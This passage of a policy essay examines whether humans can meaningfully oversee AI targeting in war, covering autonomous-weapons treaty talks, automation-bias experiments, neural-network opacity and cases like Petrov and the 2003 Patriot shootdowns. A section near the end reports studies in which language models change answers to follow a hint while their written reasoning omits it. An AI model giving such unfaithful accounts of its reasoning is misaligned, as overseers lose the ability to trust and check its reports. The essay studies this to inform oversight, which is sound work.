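The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a lower standard of intent in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo. It held that a reckless attack on civilians could count as wilful. Under that standard, a commander who knew of frequent errors and still gave Brandt twenty seconds would be more likely to be convicted. The International Criminal Court has generally required more than recklessness. A state can also be responsible for failing to take feasible precautions,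 even if no court convicts anyone.

Under the December draft, states "must" ensure that individuals are accountable but only "should" provide the training and interfaces that would let those individuals understand the weapon. If that wording became part of a treaty, states would have to hold someone like Brandt accountable, but would not have to equip him to make a better decision. That would reinforce the moral crumple zone that Elish describes.

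### What states want from the next text

On the last day of the September talks, Türkiye stated for the record how it understood the report, according to the United Nations transcript. It said the references to control and human judgment "do not establish new legal standards" beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control over a weapon. It accepted the word "must" only where it reflects a state's existing obligations, and opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding instrument.

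The duty to verify targets still applies, because a text that merely restates existing law does not remove it. But Türkiye also declined to accept the report's formulations as settled customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a treaty. Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but told the United Nations meeting a week later that each state should decide its forms and methods.

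The ICRC wants binding rules that go beyond existing law. They would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict all others to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target in the morning, when it carries soldiers, but not in the afternoon, when its passengers are civilians. A tank does not change in this way, so those who send a weapon against tanks need to know less about what has happened since launch. The restriction would not stop the software from mistaking a tractor for a tank, so people would still need to understand how the weapon fails.

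By September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch. Seventy of them belong to the convention, where they are a majority. That month, Austria warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would not resolve the remaining disagreements.

As a compromise, the Review Conference of November 2026 gave the expert group two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said in Anews that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding one. It noted that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument. If the group continues to work by consensus, Russia, Türkiye or the United States could each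 block a duty to ensure that operators understand these weapons, even if most members want one.

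## Whether people who approve machine recommendations catch the errors

A government that requires a human to approve each target presumably expects that person to stop some of the machine's mistakes. Researchers have tested people in this role for decades. In some experiments, people gave up correct answers because a machine randomly contradicted them. In others, soldiers and cadets were more inclined to distrust the machine than to follow it.

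### Complacency and automation bias

In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. They distinguished automation bias from complacency, in which a person relies on a machine without watching it closely. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises the review as finding that both result from how people divide their attention, and that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to think about. A conscientious operator with three other screens to watch is therefore also at risk. Parasuraman and Manzey also found automation bias among experts, and concluded that training and instructions did not prevent it.

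The bias can lead to errors of commission, as when Brandt approves a strike on a tractor because the software proposed it, and errors of omission, as when Adler overlooks a rocket launcher on her video because the software did not mark it. Most of the newer experiments test only errors of commission, so they don't show whether people notice what the machine fails to report.

Better software can make people worse at catching its errors. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found more automation bias when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied, probably because people who check a reliable machine seldom find errors. Better software may still be worth having. If software is wrong 10 times in 100 and the operator catches half the errors, 5 get through, whereas if it is wrong twice in 100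 and the operator catches neither error, only 2 get through, even though the operator contributes nothing.

### Nine thousand members of the public

Until recently, few experiments on automation bias used military tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave a military task to 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

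Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had 7 or 10 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random.

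Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background in AI switched 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little more background and 16 per cent for those with the most. They attribute this to overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but too little to know its limits. Few participants were close to expert, though, as only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

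This curve shows who relies on AI, not who catches its errors, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Most participants also had good reason to want help, because on average they identified 2.65 of the 5 practice aircraft correctly, and guessing would have given them 2.5. Those who got every practice aircraft right switched after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got them all wrong.

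### Kill decisions with a random adviser

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people responded to worthless advice from an AI. They ran one experiment with 135 students and another with 423 American adults online.

Each participant saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each. Every photograph carried a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had carried. A robot gave advice, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes. The robot did not process the images at all, and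 its advice contradicted the participant half the time, regardless of who was right.

When the robot contradicted them, the students changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases and the online adults in 67 per cent. In those cases, the students' accuracy fell from 72 per cent for their first answers to 54 per cent. The online adults' accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent, which is worse than chance. The robot's manner made little difference. Online, people changed their answers 65 per cent of the time when the machine's answer appeared in a text box and 68 per cent when a humanoid robot spoke it.

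These results are alarming, but the participants had almost nothing to check the advice against. They could look at the last photograph for as long as they liked, but it couldn't settle the question. They had only a faint memory of a symbol, and nobody told them after each round whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was useless. This is close to Brandt's position and far from Adler's.

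The participants deferred selectively. They gave up a correct answer less readily than a wrong one, and "civilian" less readily than "enemy". Students who kept their first answer when the robot disagreed had also been more confident in it, at 66 on a 100-point scale compared with 49 for those who changed it. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

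### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves. After adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians.

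The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as well tested as for one described as untested, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. Paying attention to testing is generally a good habit, but it could not help the cadets here because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in practice compared with the civilians' 52. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and people became much more familiar with AI in that time. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey.

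The study reports that both groups rejected right advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds counted, but this figure is probably too high and so overstates their distrust of the AI. The total for the cadets is 516 rounds, about what it would be if the study had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent = 519), including those in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who kept a right answer that matched the advice would count as rejecting right advice. The same method would exaggerate resistance to wrong advice, because a cadet whose wrong answer matched the advice had no reason to switch.

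Better evidence of distrust comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a close replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement. The aversion was strongest when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage.

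This is the most relevant experiment so far, because the participants were military and the system was realistic. It gives good reason to doubt that soldiers will approve whatever a machine recommends. But reluctant operators aren't necessarily better at spotting errors. If they reject good and bad recommendations at the same rate, the strikes they approve will be no more accurate. Experiments also lack the pressure of a commander waiting for the next target.

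Experience with an adviser does not make people immune to its influence. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an assistant for three months, 41 with a robot and 21 with a human. The cadets then chose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, and 30 of the 62 cadets shifted their choices towards it. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 shifted their choices again.

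The dilemma had no correct answer, so the study cannot measure how many errors people catch. Its most useful finding is that the human and the robot were equally persuasive, so some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to a colleague. In the nine-country study, too, a well-tested human analyst changed more minds than any other adviser.

Armed forces have also begun to use language models. ARI, an American policy group, cites reports that the United States used Anthropic's Claude within its Maven targeting system during the 2026 war with Iran. No published experiment seems to measure how often officers catch a language model's errors in such work. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that overreliance is harder to measure with these models than with older aids because they are conversational, give complex answers and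 have many uses. A written assessment may be right about a vehicle and wrong about the family living next to it, so researchers cannot simply score it as right or wrong. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* adds that fluent explanations make the advice more credible, which would tend to make errors harder to catch.

### What helps people to catch errors

Skill at the task seems to help. People who could recognise the aircraft or were confident about what they had seen resisted advice best. If this carries over to targeting, an army would gain more from teaching operators to tell a tractor from a tank on drone video than from warning them about automation bias.

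The evidence on training is mixed. The 2010 review reached a pessimistic conclusion, while the West Point results are encouraging but may reflect the kind of people who become cadets. Both could be right if general instructions to be careful help little and practice with a specific task helps more. None of the newer experiments tests this directly by comparing trained operators with a similar untrained group.

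Accountability can also help, depending on what people must answer for. In an experiment published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer automation errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that people may also rely on a system to avoid responsibility for the outcome. Brandt's superiors ask him to justify refusals but never approvals, and that kind of accountability would make him approve more.

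Designers have tried to make people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first or showing the advice only on request. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced overreliance. But thinking first helps little when people have no evidence to think about. In Holbrook and colleagues' own study, participants had to answer before they heard from the robot, and most still gave way when it contradicted them.

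### What combat would change

A trained crew might catch more errors than any of these participants. Its members would know their own system, and could learn from their mistakes if someone told them what they had hit. Adler knows about the trouble at dusk, whereas the people in the laboratory knew nothing about when their adviser failed. Crew members can also ask one another for a second opinion.

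Other differences would probably make the crew do worse. The experimenters made about half of the advice wrong, but a crew with good software might approve hundreds of correct targets before a wrong one appeared, and by then might have stopped checking. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, which is too short to show how attention fades during a night watch.

The participants also faced no consequences for refusing. In combat, a refusal may let an enemy escape or annoy a superior. Kahn and colleagues point out that an army's procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. An operator who then approved a wrong target would be following orders, and no test of individual psychology would predict that mistake.

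Fear might make a soldier check more carefully, or it might make him more willing to accept the machine's answer. We therefore cannot infer from the experiments what share of machine errors a trained crew would catch in combat. An army could estimate that share by mixing known errors into the recommendations a crew reviews in its normal work.

### What a given catch rate achieves

Even without a reliable figure, one can work out how much a given catch rate would achieve. The formula that compared Adler with Brandt used approval rates, but a catch rate is a rate of refusal. Let *e* again be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong ones that the operator rejects, and *f* the share of right ones that he rejects. The share of errors among the approvals is then

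*e*(1 − *h*) / [*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If *h* equals *f*, as it does for Brandt, the result is *e*.

Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. The catch rates in the table are invented.

| Operator | Wrong ones rejected (*h*) | Right ones rejected (*f*) | Wrong approvals | Right approvals | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100 | 900 | 10% |
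| Refuses half at random | 50% | 50% | 50 | 450 | 10% |
| Catches few errors | 20% | 5% | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Catches most errors | 80% | 5% | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The operator who refuses half the targets at random prevents 50 wrong strikes, which matters a great deal to the people who would have been hit. But his commander could have achieved the same result by discarding half the list at random. The operator who catches few errors does little better than no review, even though the logs would show 65 refusals.

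Those refusals could also get him into trouble, because about 7 in 10 of them were mistakes (45 of the 65 targets he refused were right). Even a good operator can look bad by this measure once the software improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong, an operator with an *h* of 80 per cent and an *f* of 5 per cent refuses 8 wrong targets and about 50 right ones. A commander who sees that most of his refusals were unnecessary may tell him to stop refusing, although he catches 4 in 5 of the errors.

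### Review time and the number of targets

At 20 seconds each, 1,000 reviews take 5.6 hours, which one person can finish in a shift. At 10 minutes each, they take 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. If the longer review raised *h* from 20 to 80 per cent, the additional 161 hours would stop 60 wrong strikes, or one for every 2.7 hours. Few people would call that too much time. But a commander with a single operator would get 48 reviewed targets in a shift instead of 1,440.

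That pressure is strongest where software produces targets faster than people can examine them. Kahn and colleagues cite an account of an American army corps in which 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting cell that had needed over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. An army that saves so much labour could assign some of the freed staff to review. Putting 21 people on a shift to examine 1,000 targets properly would take about 1 per cent of the staff saved. An army's decision to do this depends on whether it wants the software to save staff or to produce more strikes.

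Longer reviews do not guarantee that people will catch more errors. In the experiment with the random robot, people had unlimited time and still did badly, because there was nothing to find. Ten minutes would help Adler far more than Brandt, who would have only a coordinate to examine.

A minimum review time set in law has the same weakness. ARI argues that short decision times turn supervision into rubber-stamping, and in April 2026 it proposed that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could obtain waivers, and urgent defences would be exempt. The requirement would prevent approvals too fast for anyone to have read the screen. But 5 seconds is a quarter of the time Brandt gets, and at that pace one person could approve 1,000 targets in under an hour and a half.

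An army that doesn't have time to review every target for 10 minutes could reserve the longer review for doubtful ones. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 recommendations come from images taken at dusk, including 70 of the 100 errors. Reviewing those 200 for 10 minutes each and the rest for 20 seconds each takes about 38 hours. With the same invented catch rates, 14 errors get through at dusk and 24 at other times, so about 4.3 per cent of approvals are wrong. This works only if someone knows beforehand that the software makes more errors at dusk. If the army picked 200 recommendations at random for the longer review, they would contain only about 20 of the errors, and 68 errors would get through for the same 38 hours of work.

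## Whether an operator can understand an opaque AI system well enough

Adler knows to look harder at dusk because someone found the problem and told her. Nobody could have found it by reading the software, because modern image recognition relies on neural networks, whose workings even their designers can't read. People have to learn about a network's faults from trials or from whatever explanations it can produce.

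### A radar and a neural network

A radar is complicated, but its designers specified what each part does. The radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. If the delay is *t* and the speed of light is *c*, the range is *ct*/2, so an echo that returns after 100 microseconds comes from 15 kilometres away. When the screen shows an aircraft that isn't there, an engineer can follow the signal back stage by stage to find the cause. She can also calculate how much the echo will weaken in heavy rain before anyone has used the radar in a storm.

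A neural network also consists of simple parts. Each unit multiplies its inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ by numbers called weights, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and applies a fixed function *g* to the total, so its output is *g*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*). A network that labels images may have many millions of these weights. During training, a program feeds the network labelled pictures and repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to reduce the network's errors, so nobody chooses the weights directly.

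An engineer can inspect every weight in a neural network, but she won't find one that stands for a turret. If the network labels a tractor a tank, she can repeat the calculation and find that every multiplication was correct, so there is no faulty part to replace. Lin contrasts this with conventional programs, which a person can at least in principle trace from input to output. A conventional program with millions of lines can also be too complex for people to understand, but its programmers decided what each piece should do, which helps them predict how it will handle cases they have never tried.

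Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover something similar from neural networks by finding internal parts that respond to recognisable features or carry out recognisable steps. They have had some success, and a tester might one day use their methods to discover that Adler's software relies on shadows. For now, these methods are more likely to help the tester than an operator with ten minutes to decide.

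### The argument that approval is uninformed

The cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz argues that human oversight of AI in war may be an illusion. His essay for *MIT Technology Review*, published in Italian as *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra* (2026), starts from the fact that nobody fully understands how AI works internally. A reply on the LessWrong forum, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, summarises his main point as an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what an overseer can understand before the weapon fires.

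This differs from automation bias, which leads people to neglect information they have. Even if Adler is perfectly attentive and spends all ten minutes on one image, she can't tell whether the software labelled the object a tank because of its turret or because of its long shadow. If she approves based on the label, she does so without knowing what the label means.

Testing does not fully solve the problem, because a network can pass for the wrong reason, like the wolf classifier that had learned to detect snow. A network that responds to turrets and one that responds to long shadows could give identical labels in every midday trial. A trial at dusk would distinguish them, but testers would have to think of running one.

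Maoz's argument goes too far if it implies that nobody can make an informed decision about something without knowing how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing how they worked, but could still make informed decisions because they knew a good deal about doses and dangers. Adler can also look at her video, which may show a turret regardless of what the software responded to. The argument is strongest against Brandt's arrangement, where the label is the only evidence.

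The LessWrong reply agrees with Maoz that interpretability research is important, but objects to the word "intention". Its author thinks that networks have no intentions, and that people who look for them will use the wrong tools. This may be right, but the argument doesn't depend on the word. Whether or not the network that responds to shadows intends anything, it computes something other than what its buyers wanted, and the overseer doesn't know this.

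### Relying on tested behaviour

The reply proposes functional understanding instead. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile must know what it can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use, but she doesn't need to understand its guidance algorithm. She is accountable for the decision to fire it. The author wants military AI to become "statistically legible" in the same way, through hundreds of tests in realistic and hostile conditions, with published error rates. An AI component would also have to outperform the human process it replaces at the same task and in the same conditions.

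That last requirement is a good one, because people also misidentify targets and seldom measure how often. The comparison with the Tomahawk is less convincing because Adler's software, unlike a missile or a mortar, helps choose the target. Engineers can also predict much of what a conventionally programmed guidance system will do in conditions that fall between those they tested. Medicines are a closer comparison. Regulators approve some drugs without a good understanding of how they work, because trials have shown what they do in patients like those who will take them.

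An experiment with a computer game shows functional understanding in practice. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked online workers to judge whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They earned nothing if they declined the advice and had the answer worked out for them.

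A worker who always accepted Marvin's advice would average 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents a round. A worker who knew exactly when Marvin was wrong would average 3.2 cents with the same AI. The errors followed a pattern, such as failing on every blue square, which workers could learn from the result of each round without seeing inside Marvin. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues call this pattern the system's error boundary. Adler's knowledge about dusk is partial knowledge of such a boundary.

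The game helped people learn because the pattern was stable, there were many rounds and the workers found out at once whether they were right. The researchers also found that people learned simple, consistent patterns more easily than complicated or partly random ones. Some military tasks offer similar conditions. A crew defending a base against mortar rounds can fire at many practice targets and see within seconds whether it hit them, whereas Brandt may never learn what stood at the coordinate he approved.

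### Where the tests stop being a guide

**New surroundings** can change an error rate even if the software stays the same. The drone's invented error rates are 1 in 100 at midday and 1 in 5 at dusk. If testers showed the software nine midday images of tractors for every one at dusk, they would measure an overall error rate of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 2.9 per cent. If a unit then used the software equally often at both times, the rate would rise to 10.5 per cent.

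A commander can calculate this from the two separate figures, but with only the average he would expect 2.9 per cent. If the tractors in the new valley are a model that never appeared in the trials, the separate figures may not apply either. Lin describes machine learning as fundamentally statistics, which finds correlations rather than causes. A correlation between long shadows and tanks in the training pictures need not hold elsewhere.

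An enemy who adapts makes this worse, because he partly decides when and where the software operates. Once he notices that strikes miss more often at dusk, he can move his armoured vehicles then, and the relevant error rate becomes 20 per cent. People testing drugs or aircraft don't face an opponent who adapts in this way. Weapons testers can hire people to play the enemy, which helps to find the weaknesses those people think of.

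Software updates can make an operator's knowledge out of date. Halfway through the 150 rounds of the game, some workers received a new version of Marvin that was right 85 per cent of the time instead of 80. The workers did better if the update introduced no new kinds of error. But when the new version made mistakes on objects that Marvin had previously got right, they did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate version, because they had to relearn when Marvin was wrong.

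Ordinary retraining can cause this. In one of the researchers' simulations, a model that predicted deaths in hospital became more accurate overall after training on more data, but it gave the right answer in only 40 per cent of the cases its predecessor had got right. Developers can penalise new errors during training, often with little loss of accuracy. Otherwise, an update might fix the problem at dusk and introduce a new one at noon, while Adler continued to distrust the system at dusk and trust it at noon. A force that updates its software therefore needs to retrain its operators as well as retest the system.

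Rare events are hard to test because test data contain few examples of them. If software passes *n* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. After 300 clean trials, it could still fail as often as once in 100. If an ambulance appears beside a rocket launcher in 1 image in 1,000, a set of 5,000 test images would contain about five such cases. Software that handled all five correctly could still fail in up to 45 per cent of such cases. Testers can stage more of these scenes, but only if someone has anticipated them.

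### Whether explanations help people to reject wrong advice

If tests cannot cover everything, an explanation might help the operator spot an error as it happens. Early experiments seemed encouraging because people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed a problem with them. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. The explanations helped, but people would have done better still by always following the AI's advice.

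The researchers therefore chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other. In the study, 1,626 people judged the tone of beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

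Later work has mostly found the same. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when the AI gave a wrong suggestion with a written explanation, people with no experience of AI who had first chosen correctly switched to it 73 per cent of the time. Among people with AI experience, bar charts misled more often than any other format, 59 per cent of the time.

Explanations can also make people suspicious without making them more accurate. In an experiment reported in Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, people overrode a recommendation 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

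*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent figures. In the study, 240 people judged whether used-car prices were reasonable, with advice from a language model that was right in 75 per cent of cases. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference small enough to be chance. By the formula used earlier for approved strikes, about 22 per cent of the advice people followed was wrong, with or without explanations, only slightly below the 25 per cent of all advice that was wrong.

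The same experiment also tested a setup closer to a military system that combines several sensors. Some participants saw separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications, as well as the overall verdict. They followed correct advice more often but rejected less of the wrong advice (35.8 per cent compared with 41.9). When the two assessments agreed, participants took this as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the verdict was right. Seeing the assessments disagree hardly affected their decisions.

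In a real system, agreement between sensors would often mean something, but two outputs from one model are still not independent information.

**Evidence that people can check** does seem to help. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional language model. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so an operator who looked only for contradictions would miss most of the errors.

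Explanations may discourage people from checking an AI's output. In a fact-checking experiment, Warren (2026, *Show me the evidence*) found that people regularly consulted the evidence behind an AI's verdict, but less often when they also had a written explanation. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, which is sensible as long as people can recognise bad explanations.

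Most of these participants were laypeople doing civilian tasks, and a trained officer might find faults in an explanation that a layperson would miss. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliance depends largely on whether a person can verify a claim independently. That strengthens the case for giving Brandt a second camera before an explanation.

All four groups in the used-car experiment were less accurate than the AI alone, at between 62 and 67 per cent. They rejected about two pieces of correct advice for every incorrect one. Mishra and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. War on the Rocks uses the same kind of finding to argue that a human in the loop sometimes makes a system perform worse.

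But these accuracy scores treat both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If the operator wrongly refuses to attack a tank, the unit can often attack it later, but nobody can undo a strike on a farmer. An operator who wrongly refuses two strikes on tanks for every strike on a tractor he prevents lowers the software's score, but may still be worth having.

### Whether a language model's reasons are its real ones

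Language models write out reasons in fluent prose, often as a "chain of thought" before the answer. An officer who reads this may feel that he has followed the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes plausible explanations, which make sense to a reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give the reader unjustified confidence.

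Researchers often test the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning by asking a question, then asking it again with a misleading hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical failure, in which the answer changes to match the hint but the written reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions it. Early studies found the same effect when researchers only reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026).

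A model used for intelligence might receive a note that the commander expects a rocket launcher in a certain village. Its report could then cite the shape and size of a vehicle there as the reasons for identifying it as a launcher, even though the model based its conclusion on the note. An officer reading the report would take it as independent support for the commander's belief.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason at length mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20 per cent of the time. Their stated reasoning is still more faithful than that of models without this training. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness also depends on the task and on how the reasoning is structured. Models have changed a good deal since 2025, so the figure may not apply to those now in use.

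*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research finding that a model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. In other cases, a model may keep writing long after its answer is fixed. A long calculation of a missile's flight time may therefore be a more trustworthy record of the model's reasoning than a paragraph on why a vehicle looks hostile.

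An officer can use the stated reasons without assuming that they reflect how the model reached its conclusion. If the report mentions a turret, Adler can look for one on her video. Finding it tells her something about the target even if the model relied on something else. She can't check a factor that the report leaves out. Analysts can look for such factors by rerunning the question without the commander's note. They can also change a detail that the report called decisive and see whether the conclusion changes. *Position* (2026) describes this kind of test. Both tests take time, so they suit an assessment prepared over several hours better than a twenty-second approval.

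### Prohibition, or testing and limits

Sceptics and defenders of testing disagree about a system that has done well in trials but whose workings remain opaque. Both would reject a system that nobody had examined.

The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) argues that governments are adopting military AI without fully understanding its accuracy or limits, and she supports a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Part of her argument would hold even if testing were perfect, because a weapon that could reliably recognise individuals would also be useful for assassination.

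By contrast, the LessWrong reply would rely on published tests and on holding commanders responsible for how they use a system with known limits. Wood would add tight restrictions on where and when a weapon operates. A War on the Rocks article argues that human control is sometimes impossible or illusory, and that insisting on it can distract from other ways to make AI safer.

Their factual disagreement is about how well a system's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in war. If error rates measured in trials roughly hold in combat, a commander can plan around them and an operator can know when to be suspicious, even though neither understands the network. If the rates often rise tenfold in untested conditions, people who rely on the published figures will underestimate how often the system fails. The answer probably differs by task, because intercepting mortar rounds over a base is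 much closer to trial conditions than finding fighters in a city is.

An army could test whether it understands a system well enough by recording the error rate it expects in each setting and comparing it with what investigators later find at the strike sites. No force seems to have published such a comparison for targeting software, and some may lack the records to make one. According to Hehir, the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024 and replied that it could not determine whether its forces had used AI, which it would need to know to calculate how often the AI was wrong.

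## What human approval amounted to in recorded cases

Armed forces rarely publish how often their targeting systems are wrong, so most of the evidence on human approval in war comes from individual cases that investigators and journalists have reconstructed. The people in these cases differ as much as Adler and Brandt do in what they knew, how much time they had and what they could refuse.

### The officer who doubted the satellites

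On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, then reported four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable.

Petrov had no power to launch anything or to stop a launch. His job was to assess the warning and report to leaders who would have had only minutes to respond. He decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes this as a decision not to alert his superiors, but Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes, no missile had landed. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected off high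 clouds as the glow of missile engines.

In interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for his doubt. He had learned that an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, so five made little sense as an attack but could easily be a fault. He knew the satellite system was new and thought its builders had rushed it into service. Colleagues who watched the satellites' optical images saw no missile. Ground radars did not confirm the attack either, although this was weak evidence at first because radar can't detect a missile still below the horizon.

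Petrov had a functional understanding of the system and some information that did not come from its computer. He was also an engineer who had worked on the system's operating instructions. Most of the other officers in the job were career soldiers, and he believed they would have reported an attack.

Petrov's case is less reassuring than its fame suggests, because he later said he was only about 50–50 on whether the alarm was false. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep his log during the alarm, which was unlikely to encourage other officers to trust their own judgment as he had. How close the world came to war is also disputed. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that no single officer could have started a nuclear war, because a Soviet response required confirmation from several systems.

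### Patriot crews in 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar and classifies them by how they fly. It can fire with an operator's approval or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile coming straight at them. They sent a coded radio query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

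The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its Board of Inquiry's findings in May 2004. The crew had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered many types from around the world, although the crew needed to recognise only the few that Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked the fuller picture of the airspace that other units had.

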